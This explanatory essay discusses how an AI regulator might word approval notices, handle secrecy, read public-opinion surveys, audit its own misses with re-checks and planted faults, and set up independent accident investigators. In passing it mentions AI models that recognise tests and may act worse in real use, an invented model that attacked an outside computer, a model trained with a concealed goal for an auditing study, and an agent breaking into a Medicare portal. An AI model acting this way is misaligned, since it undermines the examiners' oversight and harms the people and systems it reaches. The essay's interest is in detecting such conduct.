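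In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter published a study of the gap in New Zealand between what the public expected of auditors and what it thought they delivered. About 34% of the gap came from unreasonable expectations, such as wanting auditors to guarantee the accounts. Another 16% came from auditors doing their existing duties badly, and the remaining 50% from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that neither the law nor professional standards required. Better explanations could therefore close only about a third of the gap, and an AI regulator shouldn't rely on disclaimers to excuse a weak examination.

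For the part that explanations can close, a short statement of three facts would help.

Stating what the tests covered corrects the belief that the whole system is safe. If a regulator writes "passed tests for help with cyberattacks" instead of "passed", readers can see that nobody checked the system's medical advice.

Stating **the assurance level** corrects the belief that auditors would have caught any lie. At the lower levels, auditors trust much of what the company tells them. A notice should explain this in a sentence, since few readers will know what "level 2" means.

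**An expiry date** helps keep readers from assuming that last year's result still holds. The date should be a maximum, because a change to the model can make the result worthless much sooner. Brundage and colleagues also want every AI audit report to follow a standard structure that includes the scope, the level, and the auditors' reasoning and recommendations, so that readers can compare reports.

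Financial auditing suggests that such statements have limits. From 2013, British auditors of large listed companies had to describe the main risks they had examined, how large an error had to be before it mattered, and what their work had covered. In 2018 Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues found no clear change in how investors reacted to the longer reports. Investors may already have known most of what the reports contained. Members of the public know much less about AI, so those who read a notice have more to learn from it.

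### A sample notice

The notice below concerns an invented assistant, Marram 2, from an invented company, Pellworth. "We" means the regulator.

| | |
| --- | --- |
| **Decision** | Approved for public use, with conditions, on 4 March 2027 |
| **What this covers** | Marram 2, version 2.3, in Pellworth's own app. It does not cover other companies' products that use Marram 2. |
| **What we tested** | Whether people could get help with a cyberattack, and whether Marram 2 broke into other computers while doing a task |
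| **What we found** | Our testers got help with an attack in 14 of 2,000 attempts. Pellworth then added a filter, and 3,000 new attempts all failed. Attempts like ours could still succeed up to about once in 1,000 times. We saw no break-ins in 300 tasks, which leaves a possible rate of up to about 1 in 100. |
| **What we don't know** | Marram 2 often recognised our tests, so it may behave worse in real use. We did not test its medical or legal advice. |
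| **How thoroughly we checked** | Level 2 of 4. Auditors repeated some of Pellworth's tests, read records and interviewed staff. They could have missed a skilled deception. |
| **Conditions** | Pellworth must keep the filter on and tell us about any break-in within 24 hours. |
| **Valid until** | 4 September 2027, or until Pellworth changes the model or the filter |
| **What we left out** | The wording of the 14 successful attempts, and one security weakness. An independent judge read the full report and agreed. We will review this on 4 June 2027. |
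| **Earlier decisions** | We refused version 2.1 in January 2027 because it attacked an outside computer during a test. |
| **Who is responsible** | Amina Clarke, chief examiner. The board approved her recommendation by 7 votes to 2, and both dissenting members have published their reasons. |
| **If something goes wrong** | Call or write to us. You do not need to know how Marram 2 works. |

Some people will read only the first line, so the product should show "Approved with conditions until September 2027" rather than a green tick. The notice gives the number of attempts, because a clean result means little without it, but doesn't explain how the model works.

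Before using such a notice, the regulator should test it on ordinary readers and ask what they think it guarantees. If 60 out of 200 believe that examiners have checked Marram 2's medical advice, the notice has failed, even if it is accurate, and the regulator should rewrite it. The regulator can repeat the test every year and publish the results, which would give it a direct measure of its expectation gap.

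### What should stay secret

A regulator cannot publish everything it finds. The wording that got past Marram 2's safeguards might also work on other models. Private test questions lose their value once they are public. A report on biological risks might contain instructions for causing harm, and a description of how a company guards its model's weights would help a thief. The regulator also has to protect whistleblowers.

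Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence. Companies can reasonably keep their training methods from competitors, but they may also label an embarrassing fact as confidential. The regulator should make a company explain what damage each disclosure would do, then decide for itself whether to publish the information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish summaries or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

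Secrecy adopted for good reasons can hide safety failures. In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began withholding nearly all documents about a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the navy's reactors. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there. Under slightly different conditions, the liquid could have set off a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker. People living nearby learned about the leak more than a year later, after the commission mentioned it in a report to Congress. Terrorists could have learned little of use from knowing that a pipe had leaked. The commission later released many of the documents.

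The commission could have announced the leak without revealing the details of the navy's fuel. Similarly, an AI regulator may have to keep secret how an attack works, but it can safely tell the public that the attack succeeded, how serious it was and what the company had to do about it. If a weakness is so easy to exploit that even mentioning it is dangerous, the regulator can delay the announcement until the company has fixed it, up to a set time limit.

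Someone outside the regulator also needs to read what it withholds. Members of the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee see secret material and mark deletions in their published reports with asterisks, so readers know that something is missing. But the prime minister has to clear the committee's reports. Its report on Russian interference reached him in October 2019 and came out in July 2020, after a general election. For AI, a judge or a parliamentary committee could review the regulator's deletions, provided that neither ministers nor the regulator can block the reviewer's verdict.

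Most secrets about AI models also soon stop mattering. Once a company has retired a model and nobody can use its weaknesses to attack another model, the regulator can publish the full report. Journalists and researchers can then compare it with the original notice and see whether the regulator left out only what it had to. If several old reports match their notices, people have some reason to believe the next notice, including its description of what was left out.

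## Testing whether public confidence is deserved

Polls about AI often mix three questions: whether people want a regulator, whether they would trust it, and whether it would deserve their trust. Surveys can show what people want, and experiments give some idea of what they would trust. Neither can show whether a regulator deserves trust, because participants cannot see how well it does its job. That requires examining the regulator's own decisions.

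### What the British public wants

The research organisation NatCen ran the most careful British survey from 25 October to 24 November 2024. It did so for the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that NatCen invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel and 3,513 answered.

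In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator, but 58% also chose the companies that develop AI. People under 45 leaned towards the companies and people over 55 towards a regulator. Respondents agreed more about powers, with 88% saying they thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

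In late 2025 the institute polled another 1,928 adults about regulation alone. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, while 1% said it was "not at all" important. In the same poll, 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Parker works for the institute and uses the figures to argue for stronger laws, so the wording of the questions is worth checking closely.

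### Surveys in the United States and elsewhere

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and found similar answers. It asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a six or higher, and 48% gave a ten.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI, shown in pairs. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. They combined these features at random so that they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

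Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than putting innovation first. Giving authority to governments instead of companies made about a quarter as much difference. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred company authority, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents from all seven countries combined had no clear preference between governments and companies.

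When people rated each proposal separately, even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint. Most people seem to want AI regulated and safety to come first, but they care much less about who regulates it.

### How the question shapes the answer

Random sampling error for a figure of 89% from 1,928 people is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, but the format of the question can affect the result far more.

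| Format | What people had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating one idea | Say how important independent regulation is (UK, late 2025) | 89% called it important |
| Ticking any number of options | Pick whatever would make them more comfortable with AI (UK, 2024) | 58% of left-wing and 55% of right-wing respondents ticked a government regulator's assurance |
| Choosing at most two | Pick who should be most responsible for safe use (Britain, 2022–23) | 41% chose an independent regulator |
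| Choosing between packages | Pick one of two proposals (seven countries, 2025) | Government authority was about three points more popular than company authority |

These surveys also differ in date and subject, so format does not explain all of the variation. But people can call a regulator important without rejecting other options, while a limit of two answers forces them to leave something out. Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) let respondents choose up to two bodies. In the 2024 survey, the shares appear to add up to more than 200%, so respondents could probably choose more than two. Much of the rise in support for a regulator from 41% to 58% may therefore be due to the format.

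Another weakness of agree-or-disagree statements is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In the late 2025 poll that Parker describes, 89% agreed that companies should hold back AI products until they are proven safe, even if that means delays. Few people want unsafe products, and the statement omits the fact that no test can prove a frontier model safe. Pollsters would learn more by asking how many months of delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

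Newspapers can overstate a result further. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presented the 89% as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. According to Parker, the question was whether it is important that AI is regulated independently. Large majorities did support specific powers, but in answers to other questions.

### Whom people would trust

Sargent and colleagues asked Americans about the importance of oversight, then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among those who picked a specific arrangement, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. The researchers took "None of the above" as a sign that many people had no opinion, but it could also mean that they distrusted every option. People might also want the government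 to inspect AI systems but not operate them.

This gap between wanting oversight and trusting the overseer dates back to at least 2018. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) found that in June 2018, 82% of Americans thought AI and robots needed careful management. Only 26% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 41% for technology companies. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of such research, also describes broad support for regulation but low to middling trust in those who would carry it out.

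In the late 2025 poll, 84% of British respondents were concerned that their government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. In a separate poll of more than 2,000 UK adults, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). The public could also distrust a regulator that it sees as part of the government.

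Political division has so far had little effect on whether people want rules. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 British survey to compare the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. Laws and regulations would make 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group more comfortable with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for regulation across the seven countries they studied.

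Trust in the people who apply the rules is more partisan, at least in the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Republicans had just taken over the White House, which probably explains much of the difference. If trust in a regulator depends on which party holds the presidency, it is a poor measure of the regulator's work.

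Researchers disagree about whether people who distrust the government also reject regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used American data from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more willing to slow down or ban advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less willing. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of trust in government. But they asked only whether AI requires regulation, and someone can agree with that while doubting that the present government would do it well. It is harder to support a ban with the same doubts, because a ban gives the government a great deal of power at once.

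### Experiments that vary the oversight

To learn whether oversight changes trust, researchers have to show people systems with different kinds of oversight and compare their reactions. Few studies do this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most useful experiments, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of possible visits, chose one from each pair, and rated their trust in both diagnoses. The researchers randomly varied who had approved the system, how accurate it was, what data it was trained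 on and whether a clinician was present.

| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| AI performs better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the AI | 11.1 |
| The Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group, has certified it | 11.1 |
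| The local hospital has certified it | 7.8 |

Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. Official approval therefore mattered, but a certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a private hospital that cannot ban products, mattered just as much. People seem to have responded to a respected name rather than to legal powers, and a new AI regulator would not have that kind of reputation when it first received its powers.

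The large effect of performance also does not show that performance could win trust without regulation, because participants read as fact that the AI was better than a specialist. Real patients would have to hear this from somebody, and a company's own claim might not convince them. The experiment did not include a company vouching for its own system, so it cannot show whether people would trust an outsider more, or by how much.

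*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The 340 participants were American patients who had volunteered for health research. Four kinds of information raised the likelihood of trusting the device by 14% to 19%: regulatory approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight, and an explanation of what the AI added to normal care. How the company managed safety mattered less, including whether it looked for faults in advance or waited for them to appear. That is awkward for a regulator, because an expert can learn a lot about whether a system deserves trust from how the company finds faults.

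In two experiments reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest told citizens about safeguards in a government AI project, such as compliance with the law, human involvement and protection against discrimination. The information had little or no effect on trust. Citizens' existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers much better. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment in which transparency and apparent goodwill affected trust more than the standards a company followed.

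Information can also lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people read only about the benefits of using AI for public administration. Others also read that officials might be unable to assess the system, might come to depend on it, or might leave citizens with no good way to challenge it. Trust in government fell sharply among those who read about these risks. This is not necessarily a reason to withhold the information, since the risks are real and the earlier trust may have been too high.

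All these studies measured reactions to imaginary systems, and people may not act as they say they would. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months, while 74% worried that AI might give them inaccurate information. Many people evidently use systems they do not fully trust, so a regulator cannot take rising use as a sign of confidence.

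### Re-checks and planted faults

These experiments don't show whether the FDA deserves the 11 points. The most direct way to check any regulator is to draw a random sample of its decisions and have another team examine the same systems without seeing the original verdicts. Gujarat's re-checks did this for pollution auditors. The regulator must not choose the sample, or it could leave out its doubtful cases. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals, because a regulator could avoid approving any dangerous system by refusing everything.

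Testers can also plant a fault and see whether the regulator finds it. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its investigators had used a fake company to apply to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission sent a genuine licence within 28 days. The investigators altered it to remove the quantity limit, and suppliers agreed to sell to them. They had also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when its officials said they would visit the company's premises. The commission tightened its checks, but when GAO later repeated the exercise with three fake companies, one still got a licence.

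For AI, testers could give examiners a model with a planted flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A regulator's examiners should face tests like this regularly, without knowing which model has the planted flaw. That model must never reach the public, so someone outside the examining team has to keep track of it.

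### A worked example: eight misses in 100

Suppose a regulator has approved 2,000 AI systems. An outside team re-examines 100 of them, picked at random, and finds that 8 have serious faults that the regulator missed. The estimated miss rate is 8/100, or 8%. A different random sample might have contained five such systems or twelve, so the estimate needs a range. The usual shortcut for a 95% interval is

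p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 100, this gives 8% plus or minus 5.3 points, or 2.7% to 13.3%. The shortcut is unreliable when the count is small. A better method, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, gives about 4% to 15%. Roughly 160 of the 2,000 approved systems probably have serious faults, but the number could plausibly be from about 80 to 300.

The re-checkers will miss some faults too. If they find 16 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 80%, so the estimated miss rate rises from 8% to 10% (8%/0.8). Even this may be too low, because the faults that got past the first examiners are probably harder to find than the planted ones.

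A low miss rate does not prove that the examiners are good. Suppose the regulator also refused 300 systems, and re-checks suggest that 240 of those refusals were correct.

| | Serious fault | No serious fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Approved (2,000)** | About 160 | About 1,840 |
| **Refused (300)** | About 240 | About 60 |

About 400 of the applications had serious faults, and the regulator approved 160 of them, or 40%. Users can use the 8% to judge how likely an approved system is to be faulty, and Parliament can use the 40% to judge how often examiners miss a faulty one. When most applications are safe, the first figure can be low even if examiners miss a large share of the faulty systems. The regulator also wrongly refused about 60 systems, a fifth of all its refusals.

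The regulator should publish both figures with their ranges, and explain them in words that anyone can follow:

> We approved 2,000 systems. An outside team picked 100 at random and examined them again. Eight had serious faults that we had missed. Across all our approvals, the share with such faults is probably between 4% and 15%. We have restricted the eight systems until their makers fix them. In five cases we had relied on the same company-run test, so we are now re-examining every approval that depended on it.

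The regulator should also decide what counts as a serious fault before the re-checks begin, and publish that definition. Otherwise, officials could lower the miss rate by deciding afterwards that three of the eight faults were minor. If next year's re-checks find four misses in 100, the regulator should not announce that it has halved its errors, because chance could easily produce that drop.

A regulator that publishes its mistakes may seem worse than one that never checks for them, so the law should make publication compulsory. American law already requires this for government payments. Medicare's reviewers check a random sample of claims every year, and estimated that 7.66% of spending in its traditional programme was improper in 2024. People often mistake this figure for a measure of fraud, although much of it reflects missing paperwork. An AI regulator could expect similar misunderstandings,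 so it should publish examples of what it missed along with its error rate.

### Foreign regulators, state auditors, courts and parliaments

Regulators in other countries understand the work and do not answer to the same politicians, and in aviation their judgement can have consequences. In January 2014 the American aviation authority concluded that its Indian counterpart did not meet international safety standards. Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India fixed the problems the following year.

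Invited reviewers may be gentler because they will face reviews themselves. In 2007, a mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged Japan's nuclear regulator to be effectively independent, four years before the Fukushima disaster. AI reviewers are also scarce, since few countries have people who have examined a frontier model.

State auditors such as GAO can demand records and interview staff, and they report to the legislature rather than to the regulator's minister. GAO's work on the Davis-Besse reactor showed how much auditors can find out about a single decision. But they usually begin work after something has gone wrong, and they may have to borrow technical experts from the field they are examining.

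Courts can decide whether a regulator followed the law and gave proper reasons, but they rarely decide whether its technical judgement was right. They also hear more challenges to refusals than to approvals. A company that loses a billion in sales because of a refusal will sue, while the people put at risk by an undeserved approval may not know about it. If only companies go to court, officials learn that they get sued only for being strict. Lawmakers could reduce this bias by letting affected people and public-interest groups challenge approvals.

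Members of parliament can question officials in public and change the law, but their attention tends to follow scandals. A fixed yearly hearing on the re-check results would also give them something to examine in years without one.

### Why crash investigators do not regulate

An accident also tests a regulator, because a system it approved has failed. If the regulator investigates, it may have to report that its own rules caused the accident. The United States therefore has the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate transport accidents. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also housed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 Congress made the board fully independent, reasoning that investigators who might have to criticise an agency could not belong to it.

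The NTSB can demand documents and question witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, and the transportation department must reply within 90 days to any addressed to it. People suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions in court. This gives witnesses less reason to hide a mistake and keeps the investigation focused on preventing the next accident.

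In 1988 chemicals caught fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines aircraft, which landed safely. The NTSB asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in that type of hold, but the FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. On 11 May 1996, oxygen generators caught fire in the same type of hold on ValuJet Flight 592. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Maintenance workers had packed the generators badly, and if the FAA had investigated its own role, it might have blamed only the packing. The NTSB also named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as a cause. In 1998 the FAA ordered airlines to install it.

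The NTSB's independence has limits. It relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, although it writes the conclusions itself. Its members have fixed terms, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

AI has no established equivalent. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI searched its own records and decided when to report its findings. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic, which had built the model, to study the attacks that happened during the institute's own test. The published accounts of both incidents are useful, but the organizations behind them had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

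The nearest attempt was the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 on the model of the NTSB. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone networks. An AI investigator would need to be established by statute so that a department could not close it during an investigation.

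Investigators would also need the equivalent of a flight recorder, so the law could require companies to keep complete logs of what their agents do and to preserve them after an incident. With those logs and access to the model, investigators could rerun the same system from the moment before it went wrong, which no crash investigator can do.

### Too much trust and too little

Re-checks allow public confidence to be compared with the regulator's performance. Pollsters could ask people how many of every 100 approved AI systems they think have a serious fault that the regulator missed. In the worked example, the true number is probably between 4 and 15, so people trust the regulator too much if most of them answer 1, and too little if most answer 40.

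ValuJet shows the danger of trust that exceeds performance. Soon after the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña told the public that ValuJet was safe and that he had flown with it. Three months earlier, FAA staff had written a memo suggesting that the agency consider making the airline prove again that it was fit to fly. In June, after an intensive inspection, the FAA grounded it. Anyone who booked a ticket because of Peña's assurance trusted officials who did not yet know whether it was true. Passengers kept boarding the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash because of the same mistake on a larger scale.

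Genetically modified food gets less public trust than it deserves. Scientists agree that the approved foods are safe to eat, but Zhang and Dafoe cite a survey in which only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the health effects very well. Zhang and Dafoe find distrust of the companies and regulators involved a compelling explanation for the widespread opposition. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia's government rejected American maize partly because it might be genetically modified. Patients could likewise be harmed if they refused an AI system that reliably found cancers their doctors had missed.

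If people trust a regulator too little, it can publish its record and let outsiders verify it. If they trust it too much, it has to tell them so, which few organisations do willingly. Pollsters should therefore repeat the question after each set of re-checks. If the miss rate doubles and people's estimates stay the same, their confidence depends on something other than the regulator's performance.
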